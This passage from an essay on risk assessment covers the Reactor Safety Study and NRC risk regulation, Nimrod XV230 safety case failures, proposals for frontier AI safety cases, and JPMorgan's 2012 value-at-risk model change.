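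A notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, records what the agency's leaders wanted from the study. The general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey feared a repeat of the failed update, and had the staff add a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts. Saul Levine, who ran the study day to day, wanted a tool to help regulators resolve technical disputes. Before any calculations were done, the study therefore had a use in securing legitimacy and an intended use in regulatory decisions.

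The commissioners gave full approval in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The team still had much of the fault-tree work to do. In September Rasmussen told Congress that the results would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, quotes an AEC official, Herbert Kouts, as telling the Associated Press in January 1974 that a major catastrophe at a given reactor would happen once in one to ten billion years. The draft study did not appear until that August.

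### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually called WASH-1400. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors expected in the United States by about 1980.

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year, against one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning. It also estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. These comparisons set calculated reactor deaths against recorded deaths from other causes. A footnote explained that the graphs of fatalities counted only people who would die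 soon after an accident, not those who would later die of cancer. The summary stated that its probabilities might be five times too high or too low and did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but the NRC's press release called the risk "very low".

The 1974 draft estimated the overall probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost sixty times the figure the commissioners had expected. For 100 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 170 years. The report's summary could still be reassuring because the team also found that most meltdowns would do less harm than people had feared.

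Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk. Wellock concludes that a study "conceived of as a public relations tool" showed experts things about safety that they had not known. We can therefore infer little from the AEC's motive about whether the method could inform decisions, because an analyst who counts the ways in which pumps and valves can fail may find something unwelcome regardless of who pays for the work.

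### The Lewis review and the withdrawal of 1979

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that WASH-1400 gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, who spent a year reviewing it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low. They were confident that it greatly understated its uncertainty, because data were scarce, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study team could not properly quantify failures with a shared cause. They also found that WASH-1400 dealt inadequately with earthquakes, fires and human error, that the study team had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms of the draft, and that the writing was so unclear that reviewers struggled to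 follow the reasoning.

Lewis told the commissioners that the executive summary was not a summary and had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe. But his group praised fault trees and event trees as the best available way to quantify accident probabilities where data were adequate, and recommended using them more widely in regulation.

The industry disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the review with earlier studies by the electricity companies' research institute, argued that WASH-1400 probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. That would not have answered Lewis, who said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had no reason to think the risk was either overstated or understated.

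The NRC accepted the criticisms. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. In accompanying instructions, it told staff not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision, though staff could still use them to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms. Anyone who requested the study would now also receive the Lewis review.

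These instructions separated a fairly dependable use of the method from a much less dependable one. In the pump example, nobody may know the true frequency of core damage to within a factor of ten, but a different kind of backup pump would still reduce it more than a third identical one. But the staff mainly heard the rebuke. Murley recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", as quoted in Wellock's NRC blog post *The Reactor Safety Study*.

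### Three Mile Island and the method's return

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its main supply of cooling water failed, and the backup pumps could not deliver water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting coolant drain out. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to shut off pumps that the core needed. The accident combined a small leak, human error and a shared failure of backup equipment, all of which WASH-1400 had identified as major sources of risk.

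The study had been right about the kind of accident to worry about, and had correctly predicted that the containment would hold most of the radioactivity. But as Bartel points out, it had not identified the particular sequence at Three Mile Island, whose reactor differed in design from the one at Surry, so Wellock is a little generous in calling the study prophetic. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing the method as important to licensing, new rules and inspection priorities.

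Probabilistic risk assessment also remained in use in public argument. In 1981 the industry began a research programme on severe accidents, and by 1984 it was citing very low probabilities to try to prevent new rules. Meanwhile, some of WASH-1400's findings took years to affect requirements. The study identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

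### How the number entered decisions

The NRC first needed results for individual plants, since an analysis of Surry could not reveal a badly placed valve at another plant. In 1988 it asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used PRA to do so. The NRC's study of five plants, NUREG-1150, drew on 15 more years of research and operating data. The agency had also learned from the Lewis review. *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990) describes a formal peer review of the second draft, and the American Nuclear Society ran another. The agency already knew the chairman of its review committee, Herbert Kouts, who had given the Associated Press its odds in 1974 and had since served on the Lewis group.

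The NRC also had to say how much risk was too much. Its 1986 safety goals state that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. WASH-1400 had put an American's annual risk of accidental death at one in 1,600, so by that figure a plant could add at most one in 1.6 million a year. The AEC had used comparisons with everyday hazards to reassure people, and the safety goals turned the same comparison into a standard that a plant could fail. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC's staff came to use a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year as a working substitute.

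In 1995 a policy statement called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the data and methods allowed, and alongside the older engineering rules. Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, then explained how an operator could use it to justify a change to its licence. The operator calculates the core damage frequency with and without the change, and the NRC compares the increase with these limits:

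- Below one in a million a year, the increase is very small, and the NRC will normally consider the request without requiring a detailed calculation of the plant's total.
- Between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, it will consider the request only if the plant's total is below one in 10,000.
- Above one in 100,000 a year, it will not normally consider the request.

The limits for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early are ten times stricter. For a change to be approved, the increase in risk must be small, the plant must keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor the effects of the change.

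Suppose the operator in the earlier example wants to test its backup pumps less often, which would raise each pump's chance of failure from 1% to 1.2%. The frequency of core damage would rise from 5.9 to 7.3 per million years. This increase of 1.4 is above the lowest limit, so the NRC would look at the plant's total. An analyst who forgot shared failures would calculate an increase of only 0.44 and call it very small.

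Most frontier AI safety frameworks contain no numerical risk limit of this kind. But such a limit is useful only if operators' risk calculations are sound, so the NRC added guidance in 2004 on judging the technical quality of a PRA. By then, operators had decades of failure records, outside experts had reviewed the methods, and the rule included a number that could count against a request. None of these existed when the AEC told the public that reactors were safer than lightning.

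In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected that plants' risk studies assumed that reactor vessels could not fail and that ageing did no damage. It wanted the NRC to stop using the results until the studies improved. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety rejected this in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, arguing that the country would lose the benefits of the method. But the committee conceded that the group's author had to work from summaries because he or she had no access to the full assessments. The critic therefore had less chance to challenge the calculations than the railways had when they questioned the Army engineers about their forecasts at public hearings.

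### Davis-Besse

A reviewer of Wellock's *Safe Enough?* writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* that Toledo, Ohio, is "protected by a methodology". That methodology came close to failing at Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant near Toledo.

In early 2001 inspectors at a nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, coolant would pour out. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran another plant, Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then weighed the risk of a delay, using an estimate of core damage frequency and Regulatory Guide 1.174. They agreed to let it run until mid-February.

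When workers finally examined the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the coolant, but it did not fail and there was no accident.

The GAO, a federal audit office, concluded in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. Because the NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, its staff used a guide written for licence changes. They did not always follow it and kept little record of how they applied it. The NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had decided against an early shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The company had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections.

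The staff used the method to make a real decision, with a shutdown order ready to send, but it was still a bad one. The analysts had considered a cracked nozzle but not a corroded lid, and no calculation could make up for so large an omission. GAO's second finding is more troubling, because if officials could accept a number above the usual limit, the estimate may have restrained them less than the existence of a numerical guideline suggests.

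### NASA and the numbers it did not want

NASA had the opposite problem in the 1960s, when General Electric calculated for it that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely was below 5%. NASA's leaders feared the damage this figure could do if it became public, and the agency switched to methods that listed possible failures without calculating an overall probability. Bartel gives a more defensible reason for the switch, that NASA's fault trees produced numbers with very large uncertainties. Both explanations may be true. The estimate was far too pessimistic, since six of the seven attempted landings succeeded and all seven crews came home. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, and NASA instead gave up a method that might have shown which failures mattered most.

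After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He asked people at NASA how likely they had thought it was that a Shuttle would be lost. Working engineers gave figures of around one in 100 flights, while managers gave one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles. The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree that anyone could check. NASA took up quantitative risk assessment again after the accident.

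### Whether such small probabilities can be calculated at all

In Wellock's account, PRA began as publicity, was harmed by that, and improved once the NRC no longer needed to prove that reactors were the safest technology. Wellock is the NRC's historian, but his account is unflattering to the agency, and much of it relies on internal records. Robert Budnitz, a physicist who served on the Lewis group, was even more positive forty years later. In remarks that Bartel quotes, he said that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

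The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) that calculations of catastrophic failure are unworkable and that the authorities still present them to the public as objective facts. A reactor has so many parts, and so many ways for them to interact, that some billion-to-one combination is likely to occur sooner or later, and no analyst can list every combination. Tests and models also differ from the real plant in ways that nobody can fully check. Downer writes that engineers discuss these limits among themselves but the public rarely hears about them. In 2004 the NRC advised its staff, in guidelines on communicating risk, to avoid saying "I cannot guarantee".

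Engineers usually learn whether such judgements are sound from experience, since bridges would fall down if the calculations behind them were wrong. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, observe that reactors are too few and too varied for this, so confirming the probabilities that experts claim would take thousands of years of operation. Regulators also certify airliners to extraordinary levels of reliability, and those figures have turned out to be about right. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer argues that the calculations for new airliners cannot work in principle either. He attributes their success in practice to the aviation industry's slow changes in design and its experience from a great deal of flying, which reactor builders cannot copy.

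Accidents should then count heavily against the calculations, but Downer finds that experts have four ways to excuse them. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, some commentators said that the plant had not really failed, since nobody had designed it for so large a tsunami. Others said that an old Japanese plant showed nothing about plants elsewhere, that people had broken the rules, or that experts had now found and corrected the mistakes. Downer accepts that each defence contains some truth, and that scientists should not drop a theory at the first contrary result. But at least one of the four defences could be used to excuse almost any accident.

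Collins (2022), a retired member of the British nuclear industry, gives the most detailed reply in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* Collins objects that every collapsed bridge or dam also shows that someone's assessment was wrong, but people respond by improving the assessments and building more bridges. Collins therefore considers what Downer calls an excuse to be ordinary learning. For example, European reviews after Fukushima led British operators to buy mobile pumps and generators. Collins also rejects Downer's charge that emergency planning is insincere, and counts at least 35 nuclear emergency exercises a year in mainland Britain.

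But Collins concedes the central point that analysts cannot list every possible scenario and so cannot calculate probabilities as low as one in a million a year. Collins guesses that the method becomes unreliable around one in 10,000. It is still worth using because engineers can use it to find dangerous sequences of events and work out how many pumps and valves they need. Collins blames the false precision partly on the public, which is given absolute assurances because it demands them.

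The accident record supports Downer against the boldest claims. Collins puts the actual rate of meltdowns above one in 10,000 reactor-years, more than a hundred times the rate that designers claim for new reactors. The comparison is rough because the accidents include a British military reactor and a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and new reactors may well be safer than old ones. WASH-1400's estimate of one in 17,000, which Lewis's group criticised for its uncertainty, is much closer to the same record than the more confident estimates that came later.

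Downer's argument is weaker against Regulatory Guide 1.174, under which regulators assess a change to a plant mainly by how much it would alter the estimated frequency of accidents. If analysts have overlooked an accident sequence that the change doesn't affect, the omission cancels out when they subtract the frequency before the change from the frequency after it. The plant's total frequency is still too low, though, and regulators also use that total when assessing larger changes. The omission matters most when officials rely on a tiny total to decide that they need not prepare for a catastrophe at all. Downer and Ramana give the example of Indian Point, a nuclear plant thirty-five miles north of Manhattan.

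## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

British regulators of dangerous industries usually ask operators for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence may include a risk calculation, but that is usually not enough on its own. In March 2005 the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. Eighteen months later a Nimrod caught fire in flight and exploded. The safety case had listed the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft as H73.

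### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly on certain missions. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the safety case divides it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, gives the example of a claim that the crew are competent. This means that they have qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are reassessed periodically. The argument that they stay in practice is that a supervisor compares each person's flying record with a required minimum before every flight. The evidence includes the crew's logbooks. Out-of-date logbooks prove little, so the safety case also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month.

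People most often leave out the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the manual follows, warned that evidence without argument is "unexplained". However many test reports there are, a reader still needs the argument to know why those tests were the right ones.

A safety case's claims about dangers rest on a hazard log, a running list of everything the engineers know could cause harm. For each hazard, they record the possible causes, the likelihood and severity, the control measures, and whether the entry is still open. An open entry means that nobody has yet shown the hazard to be under control. On paper, the safety case then requires somebody to decide whether to investigate further, modify the aircraft, restrict how crews fly it, or accept the risk by name.

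Until 1974, British safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries, which officials wrote in response to accidents and could not keep up to date with technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals instead and left employers to work out how to meet them. Nuclear operators already had to produce safety cases under a 1965 act. Offshore operators had to do so from 1992, after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into that disaster, wanted an operator to demonstrate the safety of its activities "to itself" and to keep discussing them with the regulator. Safety cases became a requirement for military aircraft in September 2002.

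Cullen's reasoning treats safety cases mainly as an aid to decisions. But requiring them also moved the job of finding hazards from the regulator to the operator, who has to pay to address any that are found.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO troops over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Its crew had warnings of fire and smoke within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

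Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air pipe. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave added that the crew could not reach the fire and that the compartment had no automatic extinguisher.

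Some doubt about the cause remains, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said after the review that the cause "will never finally be determined". But the RAF's board of inquiry had also blamed fuel on the hot pipe, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions.

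The Military Aviation Authority points out that if the fuel did overflow, nothing on XV230 need have broken. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it would both have been working as designed, so a mechanic looking for faulty parts would have found none. To find the hazard, someone had to consider how the parts were placed relative to each other, and a safety case is meant to make people do that.

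### The chances to act

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that appears in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems wrote the first two parts. The ministry's Nimrod project team, the customer, did the last part itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

The analysts had their first chance when they described the compartment. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements that anyone familiar with the aircraft could have corrected:

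| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation covered the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places, and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

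The analysts also missed the route the fuel probably took, although people in the service had already seen fuel come out of that valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. No engineers or other staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part in the work.

Even so, the analysts did list a fire hazard involving the hot pipe, as H73. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. A customer who read the reports could have insisted on that work before paying.

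At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team did not read the reports carefully and had put a fairly junior person in charge. QinetiQ sent somebody poorly briefed, and later approved the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

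The project team then had to classify the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later testified that it had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said that a higher grade would have been right and would have required further action. So the safety case could have changed what the ministry did if the team had graded the hazard correctly.

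In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call". It was another chance to revise the safety case, but very few people at Kinloss knew that the document existed, and it could be accessed in full only through one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

### Safe anyway

The review blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those involved thought they were writing down something they already knew. Under that assumption, analysts have no reason to check the aircraft for the extinguisher, and reviewers have no reason to read the report.

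They were also busy with other things. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a ministry under pressure to save money. The organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased its work. Baber, whose job somebody described as "awesome", felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a layer of senior supervision. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do the same work with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Seven years later they accepted the safety case, which looked much more rigorous than the team's warning but was far less accurate.

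The review concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Careful analysts probably would have found the hazard, since the fuel leaks and the hot pipe were already known. It is less certain that the ministry would then have paid to fix it, given how it had treated the 1998 warning.

Unlike PERT, the Nimrod safety case had a small audience, mostly the few officials who had to record that it was complete. The ministry bought it because regulations required one. It may not have created much false confidence, since everyone was already confident before it began. The main harm was the lost opportunity, because for four years people had a budget and instructions to look for the danger but treated the job as paperwork.

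### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and still called them "invaluable" in 2017. The review recommended that the ministry write its own and stop buying them from industry, and that the people who fly and maintain an aircraft have a major part in the work. Each aircraft should have one short case for its whole life, with a single register of risks. The review also recommended renaming the document a "Risk Case", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. A Risk Case would be defined as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

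The review also called for an independent airworthiness authority. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons how the government would create one (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). According to Haddon-Cave, the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. However, the new authority's manual still uses the term "safety case" and its older definition, not "Risk Case". The authority has also found that military safety cases are "all too often" just collections of evidence with no argument connecting the evidence to a claim.

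Similar complaints had been made before Nimrod, after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told another inquiry under Cullen that operators relied too much on consultants, and that auditors checked paper trails without asking whether the safety case itself was adequate. Michael Power had described the same habit in auditing generally. Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence at length. The same faults appeared on the railways and in the air force, and partly survived a reform designed to remove them, which suggests that they don't come only from careless individuals.

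### Plans for what nobody can do

BAE Systems could have written a good safety case for the Nimrod, because engineers know how to keep fuel away from hot pipes. By contrast, the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody has the experience or the means to handle. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he called these plans "fantasy documents". Such a plan makes the organisation appear to be in control, which may persuade the public to accept a hazardous activity.

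One of Clarke's examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The oil companies' consortium, Alyeska, had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, with lists of equipment and response times. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled somewhat more than that. The plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours, but Alyeska's barge was out of service at the time and took more than twelve. The plan would have failed even if the barge had arrived on time, because nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that large from open water. The planners had treated a large spill as a bigger version of the small ones they knew how to clean up.

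Clarke does not think that people who write such plans are necessarily lying. They may persuade themselves as well as their audience, and organisations have to plan for some events that have never happened. A reader can still ask what experience supports each step of a plan. There was almost no experience of huge oil spills to draw on, but there was plenty of experience with the Nimrod, and its safety case didn't use it.

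### Assessments that cannot find a problem

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety work, meaning activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the safety of work, meaning whether people doing the job come to harm. An organisation may need safety work to satisfy regulators and customers even when that work does little to prevent injuries. The Nimrod safety case involved four years of safety work, but fuel could still reach the hot pipe when it was finished.

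In a 2017 article, Rae and Alexander coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that gives people much more confidence than its findings justify. Suppose, for example, that one aircraft design in ten has a fatal flaw, and that an assessor approves every safe design. If the assessor also approves 95% of the flawed designs, an approval reduces the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the assessor approves just 20% of them, an approval reduces it to about 2%. The two assessments could cost the same and produce equally long reports, but approval is stronger evidence of safety in the second case because the assessor rejects more of the flawed designs.

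An assessment that nothing could fail is no use for making decisions. The Nimrod assessment came close to this because the people who carried it out assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, although their method did identify hazard H73.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies write safety cases for their most capable models. A frontier AI safety framework covers a whole company, whereas a safety case covers one model used in one way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company must both show that it followed its framework and justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below a given capability threshold is safe enough to release. Someone independent should then review the argument before it reaches decision-makers.

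Buhl and colleagues' sketch of such a case relies on inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer asks experts which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, then tests the model for each of them. The tests must leave a margin because people may find ways to improve the model's performance after its release. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. The sketch sets the limit for unacceptable risk at one chance in ten million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This figure, offered only as an illustration, is far below the level at which Collins thought reactor calculations become unreliable.

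Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to help mainly by testing the company's reasoning. Readers who see only a table of test scores have to guess why the scores should reassure them. A developer who has to write down every step of the argument may discover that one is missing. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics have long accused them of giving false assurance. Nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous models are safe. A company that wrote a confident safety case for such a model would be doing something close to what Clarke's oil-spill planners did.

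Safety cases spread quickly in AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks, the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them, and Anthropic's later risk reports draw on their structure. Specialists in safety assurance have criticised how AI researchers use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the established practice.

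Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case before they build anything and keep it up to date until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests before release are only part of the argument. AI developers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards earlier, while they can still change the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. They also find faults in the arguments. One published template uses test results to support a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

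The complaint about timing is the most important, because a hazard is cheapest to remove while the design is still open. Kelly made the same point about conventional engineering. If developers start the safety case late, they may discover that only an expensive redesign would make the system safe, and use the safety case to excuse the existing design instead. But while an engineer chooses the shape of a turbine blade, an AI developer influences a model's abilities only indirectly and often learns what they are by testing. A safety case for an AI model will therefore probably rely more on tests than one for an engine, even if developers start early.

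Another objection is that asking a company to argue for safety distorts its judgement. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave had the same worry when he proposed the name "Risk Case". Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could become "paper safety" like the Nimrod's, but they don't accuse AI researchers of aiming for this, and they consider the testing methods rigorous.

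The best defence of safety cases is that a written argument gives outsiders something definite to attack. Suppose a company argues that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because the model failed a test of laboratory knowledge. A virologist might reply that the test left out the hardest part of the work, and an AI researcher that the testers gave the model too little time. Each has found a specific weak step that the company has to answer for. If the company had published only its conclusion, they could have done little more than disagree.

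The Nimrod case supports this defence better than one might expect. The safety case stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, a claim precise enough that an engineer at Kinloss could easily have refuted it. But it never reached anyone who both knew it was wrong and had a reason to object. For AI, the people who know better may be biologists, security specialists or a rival company's researchers. They would need to see the test methods as well as the conclusions, but a company may have good reasons to keep some of the methods secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon.

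## JPMorgan's value-at-risk limit in 2012

Hardly anyone read the Nimrod safety case, but JPMorgan Chase calculated its value-at-risk every day and sent the figure to managers who could make traders sell. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit. Within two weeks the office had switched to a new model that halved the figure, and its traders kept buying. By the end of the year they had lost at least $6.2 billion.

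JPMorgan Chase's management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each reconstructed what happened. The task force reported in January 2013, and the subcommittee published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* two months later. The bank announced the task force's report in a *Form 8-K* (2013), where it warned that regulators might see the facts differently. The two reports give similar accounts of the main events but differ on the bank's motives.

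### What value at risk measures

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a stated period. JPMorgan set its limits using a one-day period and a 95% confidence level, so losses should exceed VaR on about one trading day in twenty. The bank had helped make the measure standard by publishing its method in the 1990s.

If daily gains and losses follow a normal curve centred on zero, 5% of days fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. This gives a simple formula:

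95% one-day VaR = 1.645 × daily standard deviation

A standard deviation of $80 million gives a VaR of about $132 million. If an analyst changes the assumed deviation to $40 million, VaR falls to $66 million, although the portfolio is the same and will lose just as much in a bad week. The Chief Investment Office's VaR was in fact $132 million under its old model and $66 million under the new one. (The bank estimated VaR by replaying past market movements, so the normal curve is only an illustration.)

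The office's limit was $95 million. If VaR is proportional to portfolio size, a manager with a VaR of $132 million has to sell about 28% of the portfolio to get back to the limit, while a manager with a VaR of $66 million can enlarge it by about 44%. The choice of model therefore determined whether the traders had to sell or could buy more.

### From the breach to the loss

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a credit crisis. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the measure regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. Selling the contracts would have been expensive, so the traders in London bought others that were supposed to offset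 them. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that competitors called him the London Whale. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March.

These purchases pushed up VaR, and from 16 to 19 January the bank as a whole exceeded its $125 million limit (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Staff told them that a new model would soon lower VaR. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January, and the office applied it from 27 January.

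Besides its VaR limit, the portfolio broke a limit on how much the office would lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded this limit in January and was more than 1,000% over it by April. Staff argued that the limit was out of date. In late February, a separate model that regulators required for calculating capital indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's head of market risk wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year.

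One limit did stop the trading. On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the office, learned that the portfolio had exceeded its limit for losses if credit spreads widened by 10%. According to Metrick, she immediately ordered the traders to stop. By then they had built most of the position.

On 13 April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million, close to the previous quarter's $69 million. It did not mention the new model. On 10 May it announced a loss of about $2 billion and corrected the average to $129 million. It had gone back to the old model, which it "deemed to be more adequate", according to Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012). In July, when the loss had reached $5.8 billion, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter "poor".

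It is hard to say how much of this loss the new model caused. David Hendler, an analyst, told Treasury & Risk that it might have allowed or encouraged the traders to take bigger positions. The arithmetic of the limit supports him. But if the old model had stayed in place, the bank's leaders might well have raised the VaR limit again. They had already raised one VaR limit when it became inconvenient, and for months nobody enforced the limit on credit spreads.

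### The spreadsheet error

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. When the bank re-examined the model in May, it found a mistake in how market movements were measured. The formula divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, but the analyst had meant to divide it by their average.

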